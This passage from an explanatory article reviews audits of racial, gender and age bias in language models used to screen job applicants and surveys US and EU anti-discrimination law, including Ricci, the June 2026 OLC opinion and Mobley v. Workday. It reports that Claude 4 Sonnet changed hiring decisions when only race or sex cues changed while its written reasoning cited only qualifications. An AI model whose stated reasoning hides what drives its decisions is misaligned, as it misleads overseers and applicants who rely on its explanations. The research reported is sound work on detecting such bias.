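The score is 0 if both groups get the same mix of words and 1 if every word goes to the group that the stereotype links it with. In a typical answer about school subjects, GPT-4 gave girls five humanities and two sciences, and boys two humanities and five sciences. This gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In an answer about race, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", for a score of 1.

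Across eight models and 33,600 prompts, bias appeared for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The most extreme results need some caution because "black" and "white" also describe colours and moods. The association was weaker but still present when the test used African names.

They also tested the models' decisions. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. Biases were weaker in the decisions than in the word tests, and the models refused to answer about a fifth of the time. Forcing a choice between two people can expose a preference that separate assessments would miss, but it is less like ordinary screening, where an employer can interview both.

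### Changing only the name

Résumé audits are closer to how employers might use these models. They follow the design of audit studies, which test human employers with matching applications. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered the rate of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Such experiments are quick and cheap to run on language models, but the results from these models conflict.

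In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random, so any difference in average scores between groups would come from the names.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three embedding models. They ranked résumés by how close each one's embedding was to a job description's, then checked who was in the top 10%. Testing three models on nine occupations gave 27 tests each for race and gender.

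In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. Each model assessed 24,024 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was distinctively Black or White, and 13 of the models also assessed pairs with male and female names.

In their own study, Keita and colleagues varied the pronouns, memberships and descriptive words in 2,484 realistic résumés, as well as the names, and asked five older models to estimate a salary for each version.

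| Audit | Task | Result by race | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| An and colleagues | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men 0.30 points below White men, Black women 0.38 above White men | Women 0.45 points higher |
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank by similarity to the job | White names favoured in 85.1% of tests, Black names in 8.6% | Male names favoured in 51.9% of tests, female names in 11.1% |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Interview or not | White names favoured by 2.1 percentage points | Men favoured by 1.9 points |
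| Gao and colleagues, later models | Interview or not | No clear gap, or Black names favoured by up to 3.0 points | No clear gap, or women favoured by up to 5.8 points |
| Keita and colleagues | Estimate a salary | Less consistent than gender | Men's estimates 1.0% to 2.8% higher |

These figures measure different things. The 85.1% is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference for White names, not the share of interviews that White applicants would get. A small difference in scores can matter near a cut-off. In the study by An and colleagues, about 35% of applicants scored at least 80. At that cut-off, Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than similar White men, and Black men were 1.4 points less likely. Averaging across both sexes nearly hid the racial difference because Black women's higher scores offset Black men's lower ones.

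Other audits mostly found an advantage for women. In *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025), An and co-authors report that all five models in their later study scored women higher, while most scored Black men lower than White men. *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates.

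### Why the audits disagree

The model's age seems to be part of the explanation. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the only model from 2023 favoured White and male names, and no later model significantly favoured either. But age can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 favoured women when An and colleagues had it score résumés, and men when Gao and colleagues had it answer yes or no.

The task can therefore change the direction of the bias. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, is another example. In *Fragile preferences*, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time when it had to choose between a man and a woman. Yet in the study by Keita and colleagues, its average salary estimate was $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. This may be because a salary estimate is partly a forecast of what employers pay. If women earn less than men with similar qualifications, an accurate forecast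 would reproduce that gap.

The choice of names can reverse a result. Wilson and Caliskan first used White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, Black names were favoured in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%. The models may have been responding partly to how common a name was. Matching the frequencies isolates the effect of race better, but real applicants' names aren't matched in this way, so the original result may be closer to what they would experience.

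Other details of a résumé can matter as much as the name. Keita and colleagues used words such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female versions, because people often describe men and women this way. They then used 300 résumés to separate the effect of these words from the effect of the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the salary gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest.

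The order of the candidates can also overwhelm any effect of gender. *Fragile preferences* reports that in choices between a man and a woman, GPT-4o-mini picked whoever was in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. An audit that always listed the man in that position would appear to find a large bias towards men. Auditors can avoid this mistake by showing the model every pair in both orders, but an employer that shows it each pair only once would still get choices that depend largely on order.

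Comparing groups only with each other can miss effects that they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés without names and found that some models scored named candidates lower than nameless ones, while others scored them higher. One Gemini model scored a weak résumé lower with either a man's or a woman's name than with no name, a penalty that a comparison between men and women would have missed.

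### Did later training reverse the bias?

Gaebler and colleagues suspect that models now tend to favour women and non-White candidates because of post-training meant to correct bias. Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the change since 2023. Neither study tested this explanation directly, since both examined only finished models.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten models, all released in 2025 or later, before and after post-training. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. The researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex or age, and showed each pair in both orders.

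On average, post-training raised the callback rates of Black and female applicants by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and a few unusual models accounted for most of the change. Two models strongly disfavoured Black applicants before post-training and barely did so afterwards. Without those two, the average change for race was close to zero. Post-training is therefore unlikely to be the only reason most of the models tended to favour Black and female applicants. Pretraining text may also have changed since 2023, but the experiment can't show whether it did.

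Post-training had a much clearer effect on the treatment of older applicants. It lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45, relative to those under 35, by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The relative rate fell in eight of the ten models, and after post-training all ten called back older applicants less often, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. In one family of models whose intermediate stages the researchers could examine, the change arose when developers trained the model on example answers. That stage also did more than any other to improve the model's ability to pick the applicant whose skills and experience fitted the job, so removing it would weaken that ability.

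### Telling the model not to discriminate

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of a written instruction not to discriminate. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested the company's own model, Claude 2.0. They used a language model to write 70 questions about decisions such as whether to approve a loan, grant parole or offer someone a job. "Yes" was always the favourable answer. They then filled in each question with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 versions.

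They recorded the probability *p* that the model would answer yes, and converted it to

log[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

The discrimination score is the average difference in this number between a group and the comparison person, a 60-year-old white man. If his chance of a yes is 50%, a score of 1 means the group's chance is 73%.

Without an instruction not to discriminate, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and every non-white group, and disfavoured people over 60. The racial differences were much smaller when the question gave a name instead of stating the person's race, and for Black names the difference was not statistically significant. Emotional phrasing made the differences larger, while presenting the facts as a formal list made them smaller.

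The researchers then added a sentence or two to each question. In one version, they told the model that discrimination was illegal. In another, they said that the profile included protected characteristics only because of a technical quirk, and asked the model to decide as if those had been removed. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The decisions otherwise stayed similar, with a correlation of about 0.92 between those made with and without the instruction. The correlation matters because a model could also score zero by giving everyone the same answer.

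These results show that an instruction can work. But the descriptions were only a paragraph long and had no correct answers, so the researchers couldn't measure whether the decisions got better or worse. They also didn't test combinations such as Black women, or how the model's advice affects a person making the final decision. They warned that a good result would not by itself justify using a model for such decisions, and Anthropic did not permit automated decisions for the high-risk uses they studied.

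### When the prompt becomes more realistic

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether instructions still worked when the prompt looked more like something an employer might write. They used real résumés for information technology jobs and changed the name to suggest a different race or sex. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

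With a simple prompt, instructions not to discriminate kept the gaps between groups close to zero, as in earlier studies. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With these details, Mistral Small 24B, an open model, went from favouring Black candidates by 2 percentage points to favouring them by 11. Commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google changed in the same direction.

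| Prompt, always with an instruction against bias | Racial gap in the commercial models |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt, yes-or-no answer | Close to zero |
| Details about Meta, yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates |
| Details about Meta, with reasoning before the answer | No measurable gap |
| The same, but accepting only the top 10% of candidates | The gap returned |

Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps remained about as large when the researchers removed phrases praising diversity, which came from Meta's careers page and might have explained the direction. Nobody has established why the added details had this effect. These results show the risk of testing an instruction with one prompt and then using it with another.

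Reading the model's explanations would not have revealed the problem. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the signs of race or sex changed. Its written reasoning contained only ordinary comments about qualifications, and the researchers found no case in which it mentioned race or sex.

These results seem to contradict Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English. But a Black-sounding name is a much more explicit sign of race than a dialect, and the studies mostly used different models. A model could favour a Black applicant who writes in standard English and disfavour one who writes in African American English, but neither study tested the two signals together.

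### Editing what the model represents

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the model itself. As a language model reads a text, each of its layers represents each piece of the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Some information, including a person's apparent race or sex, often corresponds to a direction in these numbers, much as north is a direction on a map. The method finds that direction and removes the differences along it:

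1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, allowing for how much each number normally varies, to find the direction in which the groups differ.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction.
4. When the model reads a new application, move its activations to the midpoint.

If **v** is the list of activations, **u** is the direction, with a length of 1, and *b* is the midpoint, the edited activations are

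**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*)**u**

Here **v** · **u** is the application's position along the direction. Suppose texts about White candidates have an average position of 6 and texts about Black candidates have an average of 2. The edit moves every résumé to the midpoint, 4, whether it started at 7 or at 1, and leaves the component at right angles to that direction unchanged. The researchers made one such edit for race and another for gender in every layer.

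They found the directions using the short questions written by Tamkin and colleagues, then applied the edits to the realistic hiring prompts. In four open models, the remaining gaps were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edits also worked when the researchers removed the names and suggested race through membership of a college alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, whose students are mostly Black. This is encouraging because the texts used to find the directions contained no such clue.

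The edits lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than half a point for two of the models, 1.1 points for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 points for the smaller Gemma-3 12B. An earlier version of the edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. MMLU doesn't measure how well a model judges applicants, so the effect on the quality of hiring is unknown.

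An employer can make these edits only with access to the model's internals, which companies usually don't provide for commercial models. The researchers tested only Black and White candidates and men and women, and their prompts typically had no detailed job description. The edits are also a form of blinding and share some of its limits. In the admissions experiment described earlier, adjusting the embeddings to remove gender still left moderate bias, because the applications contained many subtle clues to gender. Removing the effect of one alumni network is an easier test than removing every such clue from a file of essays and letters.

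### What the newest audits leave out

Some recent models may treat matched names almost equally even without an instruction not to discriminate. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender in the audit by Gao and colleagues. Their prompt gave the employer's name, the job title and the location, but did not mention discrimination. The prompt also left out the descriptions of company culture and the strict limits on hiring that had caused the gaps to return in Karvonen and Marks's study. The audit therefore can't show whether newer models follow an anti-bias instruction more reliably.

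A change of name can also alter many decisions even when the average gap is small. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs that differed by race, or 15%, although the average gap was only 3 points. Most of these differences cancelled out because the change of name helped Black applicants in some pairs and White applicants in others. An applicant who loses an interview because of a name has a reasonable complaint even if the same model makes the opposite mistake about someone else. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in only 2% of pairs.

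Matched applications test mainly for disparate treatment. A model that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in employment would pass the audit because it would treat identical résumés from a man and a woman the same way. But it could still exclude more women because more of them had stopped work to care for children. Detecting this requires real applicants' résumés, and judging whether the rule is justified requires evidence about how well people with such gaps do the job. Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 2.0 had the same limitation, since it changed only the description of the person's age, race and gender.

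Age deserves more attention than it gets in most of these audits. Tamkin and colleagues, Bai and colleagues, and Bone and colleagues all found some disadvantage for older people, while the results for race and gender varied. Gao and colleagues kept age the same within each pair, so the models that passed their tests could still discriminate by age.

An employer that audits only its own model also can't detect when applicants are being rejected by many employers using similar models, because it doesn't know who else has rejected them. If ten employers each have an independent 50% chance of rejecting an applicant, the chance that all ten do so is about one in 1,000. If they all rely on the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance is 50%. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of their ten models usually chose the other candidate. Post-training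 raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more often about who was better qualified. The rate was 20.1% for older applicants and 14.5% for younger ones.

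## Does the law require or forbid fairness constraints?

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than the others. If the city used the results, minority firefighters could sue over the disparate impact. The city discarded the results, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued instead, saying it had denied them promotion because of race. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) the Supreme Court sided with them.

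If an employer's screening model produces a gap between groups, disparate impact law gives the employer a reason to measure and reduce it, but disparate treatment law may forbid using race or sex to do so.

### The three steps of a claim

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main US law against discrimination at work. The Supreme Court first applied it to disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). The company had required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test for jobs in which neither had much to do with performance. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. As the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sets out, a claim now has three steps:

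1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller impact.

If the model from the previous section, which rejects anyone with a two-year gap in employment, passes 95% of men and 75% of women, the women's rate is 79% of the men's. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978, generally treats a rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. The employer might respond with a study showing that people with such gaps do worse in the job. A rejected applicant might then produce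 another model that predicts performance equally well but passes 90% of men and 85% of women.

Machine learning affects each step. A plaintiff may be unable to identify which of a model's hundreds of inputs caused the gap, though the 1991 law lets a court treat a process as one practice if its parts can't be separated. The second step depends largely on the label, which is the outcome the model is trained to predict. An employer that has tested its scores only against past hiring decisions, as St George's did, has no evidence that they identify good workers. The third step may have become easier, because developers can train many models with little effort, and equally accurate models can produce different gaps. Lenders call comparing such models a search for a less discriminatory alternative.

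### Limits on the remedy

In Ricci, the Court held that an employer may not take race-based action to avoid a disparate impact claim unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A racial gap in test results was not enough. But the Court said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. This suggests that comparing versions of a model before anyone has applied is safer than throwing out its scores afterwards.

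The 1991 law is stricter about test scores. It forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A hiring model probably counts as an employment test. If so, the law bars the separate cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues proposed, even when an employer adopts them to equalise opportunity.

Reweighting and training constraints are harder to classify because they use group membership only while the model is learning. The ban on separate cut-offs doesn't mention them, and Ricci concerned people who had already taken the exam. A defender can argue that every applicant faces the same finished model, though a critic can reply that the developer chose its weights partly because of race.

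### The June 2026 opinion

The Supreme Court did not decide in Ricci whether disparate impact law is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court was only postponing the question, and The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, now considers it ready for a very different Court to resolve. On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the executive branch, told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional.

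The argument starts from the Constitution, which generally forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so an employer that is liable for the resulting gaps has a reason to hire by race until they disappear. The Supreme Court raised a similar concern in 2015, when it accepted disparate impact claims in housing but warned against liability based on statistics alone. In Louisiana v. Callais (2026), it limited part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Office reads Title VII in the same way, treating disparate impact as a way to expose hidden intent instead of a separate wrong.

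This reading makes all three steps harder for workers. In the employment gap example, the rejected woman would have to show from the start of her lawsuit that the rule itself caused the difference, rather than other practices or outside factors. The employer could argue without a study that skills fade, because a practice need only be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores would be presumed to be job-related. The woman would then need specific evidence that her alternative works equally well, including on cost.

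The Office's reading is in tension with Griggs, where the workers won even though the trial court had found no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that the risk of intentional discrimination was serious, noting that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect. That may explain the result, but the Court's stated reason was that Congress had aimed at the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motives behind them. The presumption that tests are job-related is also in tension with the 1991 law, in which Congress overrode a ruling that had left workers with the burden of persuasion on business justification.

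The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026), a reply from the civil rights side, credits disparate impact liability with making employers adopt more careful standards for choosing staff. It argues that the administration is denying workers the ability to ask whether a harmful policy is justified. The hospital algorithm supports the first claim, because a better label narrowed the gap without a quota. The Office's concern about quotas is more convincing where an employer has no better measure.

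The most important passage for developers may be the Office's claim that even a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The authorities it cites include a dissent by Justice Samuel Alito from the Court's refusal to hear a case about admissions at a Virginia school, so the Court has not clearly adopted this view. If it did, employers could face conflicting rules, because refusing an equally effective model with a smaller racial gap would be evidence of discrimination, and choosing that model because of its smaller gap might be too.

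### What the opinion changes

An opinion from the Office normally binds executive agencies but not courts, and it can't repeal a statute. Workers can still bring their own suits against employers after filing a charge with the EEOC, and judges must still follow Griggs and the 1991 law. In SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, the employment lawyer Christopher Patrick describes the opinion as a significant shift in the federal position, not a change in the statute. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns employers against treating the opinion as permission to stop monitoring selection tools.

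An executive order in 2025 had already led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop disparate impact theory from their enforcement work, according to Bloomberg Government. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, an analysis by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the EEOC's only Democratic appointee, objected to the agency's new enforcement plan because employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain biases.

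The EEOC has also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action. It announced the vote on June 30, and Ogletree Deakins, another law firm, dates the change to July 6. The guidelines had protected employers that followed them when adopting voluntary plans to correct racial imbalances. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) notes that two Supreme Court decisions on such plans, Weber and Johnson, still stand. So employers can still defend a plan in court, but without the guidelines' protection.

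The status of the 1978 selection guidelines is less clear. They set out how employers should validate a test. The Office called this process "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind the guidelines went to the White House for review. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted 2–1 on December 8 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, and that liability under Title VII remains. TrustList is a minor website, and better-known outlets have not confirmed the vote.

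The evidence for another vote that day is stronger. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) describes a 2–1 decision to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. Investigators had used these reports to decide which employers to look into. EEOC chair Andrea Lucas argued that the reports may encourage discrimination against people not considered minorities, and that the agency can still subpoena such data. Kotagal replied that "Erasing data won't erase discrimination" and that it would make discrimination harder to prove. Lucas also told NPR that using demographic data becomes unlawful if it even partly motivates an employment decision. An employer that audits its model by race should therefore keep the audit separate from decisions about individuals.

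### Credit and state laws

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. Regulators long interpreted it as covering disparate impact, but in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove that interpretation from its credit regulation. Mortgage lenders have another reason to test their models, because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims. States can also act on their own, as Massachusetts did in its settlement with Earnest.

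States have taken different approaches to AI. California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law to automated decision systems. An employer's bias testing, or lack of it, is relevant to claims under these regulations. Texas's AI law, in effect since January 2026, forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under that law, disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent.

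Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unjustified differences in impact. It also protected tests whose sole purpose was to find and reduce discrimination. Legislators postponed that version in 2025, before it took effect.

A company that operates in California and Texas can test for bias in both states. In Texas, separate cut-offs by race would be riskier than an unexplained gap in outcomes, because the cut-offs are deliberate.

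### Mobley v. Workday

In the best-known US case about AI hiring tools, which began in 2023, Derek Mobley alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability, partly because they learned from employers' past choices. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them had rejected him. Workday denies that its tools discriminate and maintains that its customers make the hiring decisions.

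Employment law mainly regulates employers, and Workday was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in Northern California still let his disparate impact claims continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that if employers had handed over the traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others, the company doing that task could be liable. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination.

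The agency theory matters because a vendor, unlike its customers, may be able to tell when hundreds of employers are rejecting the same people. The vendor also chooses the training method, so if only employers were liable, the company best able to fix a flawed model might have little legal reason to do so. But each customer may set up the software differently, which makes it harder to attribute a gap to the vendor.

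In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed the age claims to proceed as a nationwide collective action. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and did not receive an employment recommendation. The preliminary ruling let the plaintiffs notify others who might join. The group could be very large, since Workday reported that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. Judge Lin treated the recommendation system as a common policy that could affect all of these applicants, even though they had different qualifications and sought different jobs.

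No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate. Proving it would require evidence about what the models predict. The allegation that a tool learned from past choices does not establish whether it was trained to predict recruiters' decisions or the later performance of the people they hired. Bias reversal is possible if it was trained to predict performance.

The focus on age also limits the relevance of the June opinion. Age claims fall under a separate law, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which lets an employer defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age. Courts review government distinctions by age much more leniently than those by race, so the Office's constitutional argument is weak here. The plaintiffs face a different problem because federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that employees, but not job applicants, can bring disparate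 impact claims under this law. Those decisions don't bind courts in California, so the outcome may depend heavily on where an applicant sues.

### Discrimination law in the EU

EU law forbids direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which the Dutch government apologised for in the student grants case. Indirect discrimination doesn't require intent. Once a person establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove it did not discriminate.

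Under EU equality law, an organisation can defend an indirectly discriminatory practice only if it is necessary for a legitimate aim. This is a stricter standard than "helpful", the one in the June opinion. If an equally accurate model with a smaller gap is available, a lender will struggle to show that it needed the model with the larger gap. The law therefore gives organisations a strong reason to look for alternatives, although it doesn't name a measure of fairness or set a maximum gap.

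EU law permits limited positive action to make up for disadvantages. In Kalanke (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women in fields where they were under-represented. Two years later, in Marschall, it accepted a similar preference because employers still had to consider each candidate individually. A lower cut-off for women, applied automatically by software, looks more like the rule in Kalanke than the one in Marschall. In 2011 the Court also struck down an exemption that let insurers charge men and women different premiums, even where statistics supported the difference.

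The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. If a system continues to learn in use, they must also limit feedback loops like those in predictive policing. The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed above. For high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, the duties apply from August 2, 2028. The wider permission to use sensitive data for finding bias already applies, as do the older equality laws.

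### Which corrections are safest?

The table ranks four kinds of correction from least to most legally risky. It assumes that the organisation is correcting for race or sex.

| Correction | US hiring | US lending | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better label or better inputs | Safest | Safest | Safest, and fits the AI Act's data duties |
| The less discriminatory of two equally accurate models | Fairly safe before use, but open to attack if the aim is racial balance | Fairly safe, with more legal reason to do it for mortgages | Safe, and helps to show that the practice is necessary |
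| Reweighting or constraints during training | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled, but safer than automatic preferences |
| Separate cut-offs for each group | Illegal for employment tests | Generally illegal outside special credit programmes | Usually direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions |

A better label is safest because an organisation can justify it without mentioning race or sex. A hospital that wants to help the sickest patients should use illness rather than spending as its label, even if all its patients belong to one group. The same reasoning supports the admissions rubric, provided each item on it is relevant. An organisation should write down such reasons when it makes the change, since a court may later ask about its motive.

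Choosing between models carries a little more legal risk because the employer bases the choice partly on the size of the gap between groups. An employer can reduce the risk by setting its accuracy standard in advance, comparing the models before using any of them, and applying the chosen model to everyone. In the United States, the choice would be safer still if that model were also better on some neutral ground, such as relying on fewer inputs unrelated to the job.

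This legal ranking is almost the reverse of the technical one suggested by Hardt and colleagues' proof, which favours separate cut-offs for each group. Such cut-offs are also easy to explain and reverse. But they treat two people with the same score differently because of their group, which laws against disparate treatment and direct discrimination are meant to prevent.
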